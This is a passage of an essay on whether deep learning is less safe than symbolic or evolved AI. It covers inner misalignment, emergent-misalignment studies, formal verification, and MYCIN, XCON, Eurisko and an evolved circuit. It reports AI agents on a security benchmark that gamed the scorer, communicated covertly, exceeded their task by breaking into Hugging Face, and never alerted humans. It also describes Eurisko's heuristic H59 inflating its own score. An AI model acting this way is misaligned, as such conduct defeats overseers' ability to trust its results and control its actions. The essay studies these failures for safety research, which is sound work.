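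- The goals can come apart in a new situation. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, one agent goes to the door and the other goes, just as skilfully, to the red object.

Training picks the weights θ that maximise E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ is the network's behaviour and O_base is the training objective. The network picks the behaviour that maximises its own objective, O_mesa. Training therefore affects O_mesa only through the behaviour that O_mesa produces.

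Many different functions can fit even a large training set perfectly. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^n possible cases. If the training data cover k of them, 2^(2^n − k) functions with a yes-or-no output fit the data. If the data for exclusive-or leave out the case (1,1), both exclusive-or and plain "or" fit. With ten inputs and 1,000 of the 1,024 cases covered, 2^24 functions fit, or almost 17 million.

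Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour simple solutions, but a simple goal need not be the intended one. They imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well, but it would also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

Why would training produce a network that searches for plans at all, rather than one with a large stock of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose training can supply P units of optimisation, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different strategy. Training can improve each strategy directly, or it can spend f(x) units on building a search procedure that contributes x units in every situation. Each situation then gets

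(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², then with two kinds of situation the best choice is x = 1, which raises the total from 50 to only 50.5. With ten kinds, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With twenty kinds, the whole budget should go into search, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. The model rests on many questionable assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it suggests that varied work favours systems that do their own planning. Developers want general-purpose agents to do varied work.

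Evolutionary methods can have the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues put genetic algorithms in the same class as gradient descent, because both make small changes and keep what scores better. An evolved robot controller could learn to seek red things just as a network could. A symbolic planner differs because a person writes its goal. That goal may still be a bad one, but anyone with access to the program can look it up.

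This was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues thought no existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimiser, and noted that nobody had defined "optimiser" precisely enough to test whether a network was one. But the second step of the argument holds even for a network that does no planning. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The background had helped to predict the label in training.

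### The comparison with natural selection

The usual analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. It produced people who care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain. For early humans, these aims served fitness well, and pursuing them directly took far less thought than working out what would spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about reproduction. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, it would have to realise that the injury slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. In new surroundings, pursuing these aims no longer always served fitness. MIRI's example is contraception, which lets people have sex without having children.

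Hubinger and colleagues call this analogy evocative but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Others rely on it more. Some forecast a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did once evolution had produced brains that learn much faster than genes change.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that does not apply to AI. An animal learns an enormous amount during its life, but most of that learning is lost when it dies, leaving only a slight shift in the population's genes. Progress sped up dramatically once human culture could carry learning from one generation to the next. Gradient descent directly updates the weights that store what a network has learned, so AI training has no such bottleneck whose removal could set off a similar leap.

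Critics reply that this account misdescribes evolutionary history. Young songbirds learn songs from adults and chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another, so some learning outlived the individual long before humans appeared, without producing a comparable leap. Critics also argue that a historical case is still evidence after someone has explained it. Otherwise, people would have to throw out almost every precedent they use in forecasting.

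Pope's objection is mainly about sudden gains in ability and doesn't refute the point about goals, but the difference he describes matters for goals too. Evolution could shape a brain only indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. This adds to Carlsmith's objection that evolution, unlike an AI developer, had no existing concept of its goal to work with. The human case shows that selecting for behaviour can produce an intelligent system with goals of its own, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. Because it is a case of evolution, it is a warning about optimisers in general rather than about deep learning.

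### Narrow training with broad effects

There is now experimental evidence from language models themselves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned already aligned models, training them further on a small, specialised dataset of answers containing computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material.

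Other datasets have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 prompts outside its own subject.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

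The three models also appear to have changed in similar ways. The researchers took 50 harmful answers from the medical model, paired each with a harmless one, and measured whether fine-tuning had made the harmful answer relatively more likely. It had done so for all 50 pairs in the finance model and 49 in the sports model. However, the researchers had selected these pairs. A separate check used only ten pairs, and nine of them shifted the same way in each model.

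The teaching-material result suggests an explanation. A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of author. Bad advice is evidence that its author is careless or malicious, so fine-tuning on it could shift the model towards writing as such an author, who would behave badly on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and found a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors that were shared across four unrelated subjects and existed before any fine-tuning on bad data.

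Researchers can remove a direction v of length 1 from a vector h by subtracting (h·v)v. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v is 2, and the subtraction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates barely changed the rate, which was still 26.6%. These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning causes broad misalignment through these directions, but they come from one model.

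It also seems hard to train a model to behave badly in one subject without making it behave badly in others. *Knowingly Wrong* summarises work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that general bad behaviour is easier to learn through gradient descent than bad behaviour in one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

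The most worrying result for assurance comes from attempted repairs. Dubiński and colleagues (2026; also described in *Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) mixed harmless data into the fine-tuning or added harmless training afterwards. The models then looked fine in general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad data. A developer who relied on the general tests would have concluded that the repair had worked.

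Emergent misalignment arises because a network uses the same internal features for many subjects, so what it learns about one can carry over to others. In this case, bad behaviour learned in medicine spread to other subjects. Strong optimisation alone would not explain this, since nobody rewarded the models for behaving badly outside the chosen subject. By contrast, editing one of MYCIN's rules would affect only the conclusions that depended on it. But emergent misalignment also seems to require training on text by many human authors, which teaches a model how dishonest characters behave as well as what honesty is. It is therefore a problem with language models more than with deep learning as such.

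### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

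OpenAI had been running a security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 joined in.

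Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right string without using the flaw. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check their method, so hundreds of them worked on fooling it, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the strings the agents already had would have earned full marks.

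METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because the two motives overlap and an AI did the sorting, which METR had no time to check in detail. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The others ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

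The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

Much of this could happen with any capable system that pursues a score. A commenter on one investigator's personal account, published on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. A symbolic planner with the goal of passing the test and the same freedom to act might also have looked for the scorer.

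Simple score-seeking fits less well with how the agents treated each other. Some knowingly ruined their own chances of passing to run an experiment that might help the rest. Many had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but at least one still had a large budget for further attempts. One researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. If so, a tendency that developers wanted in one setting spread to another where they did not want it, much as one would expect from the argument about inner misalignment. METR did not investigate this, because how training had led to the behaviour was outside its remit.

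Deep learning made the clearest difference in the investigation after the attack. With a symbolic planner, investigators could have looked up the goal and followed the steps from it to the attack. METR instead had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote, with help from AI models that it often found unreliable. Readable reasoning helped METR reconstruct much of what happened, but METR could not determine where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes address its cause.

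### Safer, or only weaker?

Defenders of deep learning can reply that the alternatives look safer partly because none of them has been as capable. Nguyen writes that people could trace the operations of symbolic systems precisely, but that these systems performed poorly outside carefully constrained environments. MYCIN, for example, could not have attacked Hugging Face no matter what rules it contained. A fair comparison would need a symbolic or evolved system with the general abilities of a leading language model, and nobody has built one.

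The reply is strongest on inner misalignment. In the model from Hubinger and colleagues, varied work creates pressure towards systems that plan for themselves. The same pressure would apply to evolutionary search if it ever produced a system that could do such varied work. Impossible tasks, weak isolation and large budgets also contributed a great deal to the attack, and they could lead other capable systems to behave badly.

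It is less convincing on whether people can find the cause of a failure. People can still read a written goal however capable the planner becomes, even if its plans grow too long for anyone to follow. Perhaps no one could have written out in full a goal for a system as versatile as a language model, and such broad ability requires opacity. But when most of a field works on one approach, it learns little about whether the opacity is necessary, and has few alternatives if the opacity turns out to be unacceptable.

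## The case for systems designed to be verified

Some researchers would accept an opaque network but restrict what it can do. People would write down what counts as safe and how the relevant part of the world works, and a separate program would prove that the system's actions are safe under that description. This approach revives the explicit models and goals of symbolic AI, although most such proposals still use deep learning somewhere.

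In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for building AI systems that can be verified. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

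### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework pairs the AI with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

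| Component | A low grade | A middle grade | The top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
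| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier strong only at Level 8 or above, where it can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. A high grade for one component cannot make up for a low grade for another, so even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

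The verifier only has to analyze the world model and the action the AI proposes, not the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. In some fields, writing a readable world model may therefore be easier than understanding a capable network.

### An insulin pump

Suppose a trained network controls an insulin pump. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too much is dangerous. Every five minutes the network requests a dose, and a small hand-written program determines how much of that dose the pump delivers. The numbers here are invented.

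The first specification limits the dose to 2 units in any 60 minutes. The program adds up the doses from the past hour to get a total, D, and delivers either the requested dose or 2 − D, whichever is smaller. The new total is at most D + (2 − D) = 2. The limit holds for every patient and every network, however badly trained, so proving it doesn't require a model of the patient.

A dose within the limit can still be too much for a patient whose glucose is already low. The second specification is therefore about the outcome: glucose must never fall below 4 (in millimoles per litre). To prove this, we need a model of the patient and the sensor. It makes three assumptions:

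- Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most s = 2 in total, spread over several hours.
- Nothing else lowers glucose.
- The sensor never reads more than e = 1 too high.

Let G be the true glucose level, R the sensor's reading and I the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. The program allows a new dose u only if

R − e − s·(I + u) ≥ 4

The proof follows the quantity F = G − s·I, the lowest level to which the insulin already in the body could bring the patient:

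- At the start, F is at least 4.
- When an amount a of insulin acts, G falls by at most s·a and s·I falls by exactly s·a, so F does not fall. Food raises G and therefore F.
- A new dose lowers F by s·u, but the program allows it only if F stays at 4 or more.
- F therefore never drops below 4. Since G is at least as large as F, neither does G.

With a reading of 10 and 1 unit still active, the rule becomes 10 − 1 − 2·(1 + u) ≥ 4, so the largest safe dose is 1.5 units. If the network's output is 2.5 units, the pump delivers 1.5, or less if the hourly limit requires it.

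Suppose the true level is 10, the pump delivers the 1.5 units, and the patient goes for a run, after which each unit lowers glucose by 3. The 2.5 units in the body can then lower glucose to 2.5, well below the limit. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its first assumption is false. The proof also doesn't protect the patient if the run itself lowers glucose, or if a faulty motor delivers more insulin than the program ordered.

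The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies both rules but would leave the patient untreated. The designer could add an upper limit on glucose, but after a large meal there may be no dose that satisfies both limits, and someone has to decide which limit matters more.

On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, the pump's proof is at Level 10, but its specification is only at Level 3, and its patient model would reach Level 3 if experts had audited it. They also give a formula for an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001 and a step every five minutes, the guaranteed probability falls from 97% for one day to 42% for 30 days. The real probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead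 to harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want systems to check, while running, for signs that the model is wrong. If the pump's readings fell faster than the model allows, a backup controller could take over. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

### How much deep learning would remain

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They propose that every powerful program carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that chips refuse to run any program without one. They expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn its knowledge into ordinary code with a proof.

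Tegmark and Omohundro reason that neural networks are powerful because gradient descent can train them, and that the networks lose this advantage once training is over. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk, gives a toy example in which an automated method turned a trained network into Python code, and the verification tool Dafny then proved that the code adds correctly for all numbers. It is much less clear whether this can work for language. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that trained translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, and statistical methods had already outperformed hand-written rules for speech in the 1980s. Code extracted from a language model might be as hard to verify as the network.

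Their argument for the word "only" rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that, since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is convincing for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but for a system that deals with people or viruses, the lack of a proof may just mean that the axioms leave too much out. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of a proof, so a system could be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof.

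*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping neural networks but no longer training them to pursue goals. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer or event is. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

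The pump example shows why it helps to consider several theories at once. Suppose the data make it 98% likely that the patient is resting and 2% likely that the patient is exercising, and that a certain dose has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. The overall risk is 0.98·0.001 + 0.02·0.6, or about 1.3%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the dose, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

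The training objective for a Scientist AI would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power would bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current systems, which they think tend to become more prone to deception as they grow. But their hard guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and it does not establish how far a particular network is from the correct probabilities. The guarantee is therefore at about Level 6 on the verifier scale, below the level that Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio among them, consider strong.

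A system without goals could still influence the world through its forecasts. For example, its forecast of an election result could change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would have it make predictions for an imagined world in which its answers have no effect. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve some goal and feeding back the results. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

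These proposals differ in what they make explicit and in where they still need deep learning:

| Proposal | Symbolic part | Role of probability | Role of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Specification and proof, and the world model where possible | World models and guarantees can include it | Can propose actions, learn world models and help find proofs |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | The finished program, its specification and its proof | A direction for further research | Discovers algorithms and writes code and proofs |
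| Bengio and colleagues | Theories and explanations that people can question | Central to every answer | Approximates the probabilities |

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of work through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme. The tools will represent models, specifications and proofs in symbolic form, with probabilities where needed, and AI agents based on deep learning will write much of this material.

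The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, now its technical advisor, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, explains why this aim changed. General AI models improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

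The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. An earlier DARPA programme set a good precedent for protecting such systems, as its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to try to break them.

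This is a more modest goal than proving that an AI's actions are safe, because it mainly protects what an AI or its user might attack. But it can help even if the developers of the most powerful models never adopt a gatekeeper.

### Describing harm and the physical world

A specification would be much harder to write for a chatbot than for a pump. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, would invite specification gaming.

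Even software that interacts only with other software has this problem. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. Programmers can specify what their program should do, but to specify that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe everything it could affect.

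Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. Language models are a partial exception because they pick up many unstated wishes from human text, but a verifier cannot prove that a model respects wishes nobody has written down. Their better reply is to start with properties that people can specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to leave messages for one another. A ban on messages between agents is easier to define than a ban on cheating, although someone would still have to list every channel.

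Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the threats are in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the total risk, according to one analysis. Even if verification removed the software risk, the failure rate would only fall from 50% to about 40%.

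Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A critical reader replied that the proposals address a narrower question, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose guaranteeing that it cannot, but they also want to bound the risk of harm from any given sequence. The narrower guarantee looks achievable and would be useful, but it would not cover other pathogens.

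Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, and that physics already has complete laws for everyday conditions. This helps with hardware but less with living things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to overpower people would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. However, people might not be able to read or audit those models. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least exposes them. This is a strong reason to write models down, though the assumptions could still be false.

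When a fact is uncertain, a model can also cover a range of possibilities, and the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. The pump's model already does this, since "at most 2" includes patients who respond less to insulin. Raising s to 4 would also cover the runner's stronger response. But with the same reading and 1 unit still active, the largest allowed dose would drop from 1.5 units to 0.25. A guarantee that covers more possibilities leaves the system less able to do its job, and a developer under commercial pressure may not accept that.

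Finally, someone has to check that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson notes that a buyer cannot easily rule out a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and that a chatbot's user cannot see what is running remotely. He thinks guaranteeing that the machine matches the proof would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

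### Proofs about large networks

Proving things about the network itself is difficult for a different reason. In many networks, each hidden unit is either "on", passing on a positive total unchanged, or "off", replacing a negative total with zero. A verifier can use simple algebra to check each combination of on and off units separately, but n units have up to 2^n combinations, far too many to check in a language model.

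A faster method tracks only the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone show only that it lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier cannot prove that it stays below 0.5. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

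The pump avoids this problem because the proof treats the network only as a source of requests and doesn't depend on how it works inside. This is the most practical way to combine proofs with large networks. It works less well if the program that checks requests depends on another network, such as one that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can specify that the whole car must avoid collisions even though they cannot define correct recognition for every image. But the proof then depends on an assumption about how often the recognition network fails.

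Another option is to train a network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the property holds and is much easier to check than to find. The quantity F was a simple certificate for the pump. Ammann hopes this approach will make it possible to verify systems for which nobody could write a certificate by hand, such as a neural controller for a power grid.

### When machines write the proofs

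AI models have recently become much better at producing proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a version of its Astra model had solved ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and OpenAI staff helped translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quartz (2026) reports that the published Lean files contain no unproved steps. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 also includes machine-checked proofs.

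The cost is uncertain. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but it did not disclose how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve (Willison, 2026). The ten results also don't show that a model can do everything unaided, because people helped with the translation into Lean.

These advances matter for verification because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. If a proof takes 40 steps with two choices at each, there are 2^40 possibilities, or about a trillion. If a model can find a useful halfway point, it has to search two sets of 2^20, or about two million in all. The proof checker can be simple, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one that is 300 lines long. People can therefore use a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as the AI did not help write the checker.

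The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In mathematics, people have often agreed on the statement for years before anyone proves it, but for a safety property, writing the statement is much of the work. Suppose the pump's designer had written "no more than 2 units in each clock hour" instead of "in any 60 minutes". The pump could then deliver 2 units at 10:59 and 2 more at 11:01. A model could prove that the pump obeys this rule, and the checker would accept the proof.

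Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, safety will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. AI can help with those too. For example, a model could search for cases in which two versions of a rule differ, and would probably find the doses at 10:59 and 11:01. But a person still has to decide which version is right, and no checker can detect when the model has left out an important case. Using AI to help write specifications therefore requires more trust than using it only to write proofs.

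## Were symbolic and evolved systems easier to understand and control?

Much of the case against deep learning assumes that people could see how the alternatives worked. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, questioned this assumption in the institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). He summarised a common view that written logic is usually easier to inspect than neural networks or evolved programs, but that the most capable methods tend to be the hardest to inspect. He thought a logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he was less sure about 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He also asked how much transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect a system rather than on the system itself.

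"Transparent" can mean several things. A system has readable parts if a person can look at one rule or component and tell what it does. The whole is understandable if a person can explain how the parts together produce a result. Its behaviour is predictable if a person can tell in advance what it will do in a case nobody has tried. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. Most drivers can predict what their brakes will do without knowing how brakes work, and a person can understand each rule of chess without being able to predict how a game will go.

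### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, the expert system for infections, worked backwards from a question such as which organism was making a patient ill. It searched for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any it could not work out. A doctor who typed WHY in reply saw the rule the program was checking. The command HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion. Because the program had used those same rules to reach the conclusion, the list was an accurate record of its reasoning, which a language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to be.

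Doctors could also check the arithmetic. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its findings supported its conclusion. If one rule supported a diagnosis with certainty 0.6 and another with 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5·(1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This formula treats the rules as independent evidence, so if both findings were signs of the same thing, MYCIN counted it twice, and nobody could discover this by reading either rule alone.

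William Clancey found a further limit when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism. The age check was there to keep the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, though it looked like medical knowledge. The rules recorded the experts' decisions but left out much of the reasoning behind them, so a reader who didn't already know medicine could follow every step and still not know when to break a rule.

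### XCON's growing rule base

XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, it took a customer's order, worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital began using it regularly in January 1980. The company had earlier tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. McDermott's early experience suggested that rules made it quite easy to refine and extend such a system's knowledge.

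XCON became harder to change as it grew. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that the system reached 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to write its successor in.

The number of possible interactions helps explain the difficulty. MYCIN's 600 rules form about 180,000 pairs, while 6,200 rules form about 19 million. Most rules don't affect each other, but anyone who edits a rule has to find out which others it affects. Some of the yearly changes presumably came from new products, which would have required changes to any system that configured Digital's computers. Even so, an engineer who could read every rule in XCON could not easily tell what a new one would do.

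XCON was fairly dependable on ordinary orders. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 of them and reached 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University, which adds that keeping it working later required expensive rewriting. People could rely on the system's usual behaviour long after they could no longer easily understand the whole of it, and many people now use language models in the same way.

### A rule that claimed credit

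Engineers wrote XCON's rules by hand, but Eurisko, a symbolic program from Stanford, also wrote rules of its own. It searched for new ideas in subjects from set theory to chip design, and for new heuristics to guide the search. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored each heuristic as a record with named slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. One slot held the heuristic's "worth", a score of up to 1,000 for how useful it had been.

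One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat read it and could not at first understand what was so good about it. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and so to any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

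H59 is a clear case of specification gaming in a symbolic system. Lenat wanted to reward heuristics that led to discoveries, but Eurisko rewarded those whose names appeared beside discoveries. Because he could read the rule, he could see exactly what had gone wrong, though only after watching the program run. According to another heuristic, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

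Eurisko also designed fleets for Traveller, a war game whose rules filled more than a hundred pages. The program simulated battles, compared the winners with the losers and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, partly by exploiting loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win, so he was happy with such tricks. The organisers had wanted a contest between plausible navies, and they changed the rules.

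Eurisko is limited as evidence about symbolic AI because it was partly an evolutionary system, which varied designs and kept the better ones, and because Lenat intervened by hand. After about every 12 hours of computing, he went through its output and removed heuristics he thought were invalid. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament win. But Eurisko does show that readable rules guarantee little once a program can change them. Lenat could at least check its records. The journalist George Johnson explains that each concept had a slot for its creator. At the start these slots all contained Lenat's name, and as the program ran, more of them held the name of the heuristic that had made the concept.

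### A circuit that used unconnected cells

Evolved systems need not have readable parts. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells in one corner of a chip. A string of 1,800 bits set up the cells and their wiring, and the algorithm worked with a population of 50 such strings. The circuit had to hold its output at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and at another for a 10 kHz tone. Its score depended on how far apart its average outputs for the two tones were. Thompson ran every candidate on the real chip and supplied no clock, the regular signal that normally keeps a digital circuit in step.

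After about 5,000 generations the circuit did the task almost perfectly. To find out how, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another and checked whether the circuit still worked. Most cells did not matter, but a handful of those that did had no chain of connections leading to the output. They must have influenced the rest in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The same configuration worked less well on a different part of the chip, and the circuit became less reliable outside a temperature range of about 10 °C. Later analysis explained only part of the mechanism.

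The full description of this circuit would fit on one printed page, so size cannot be why it was so hard to understand. Engineers normally treat a chip's cells as switches and ignore their other physical effects. The genetic algorithm was not limited to switching behavior and kept any physical effect that raised the score, so an engineer who read the configuration as a wiring diagram would have missed part of the mechanism.

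Evolved software can also be opaque simply because it is cluttered. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant pieces, and that finding the part that solves the problem is sometimes almost impossible. How readable the result is depends largely on the representation. Anyone can read the formula that Koza's system evolved, or the angles of Rechenberg's hinged plate. Limiting the search to short formulas or a few meaningful numbers produces results that people can follow, but it rules out most of what evolution might have found.

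### High scores for unwanted solutions

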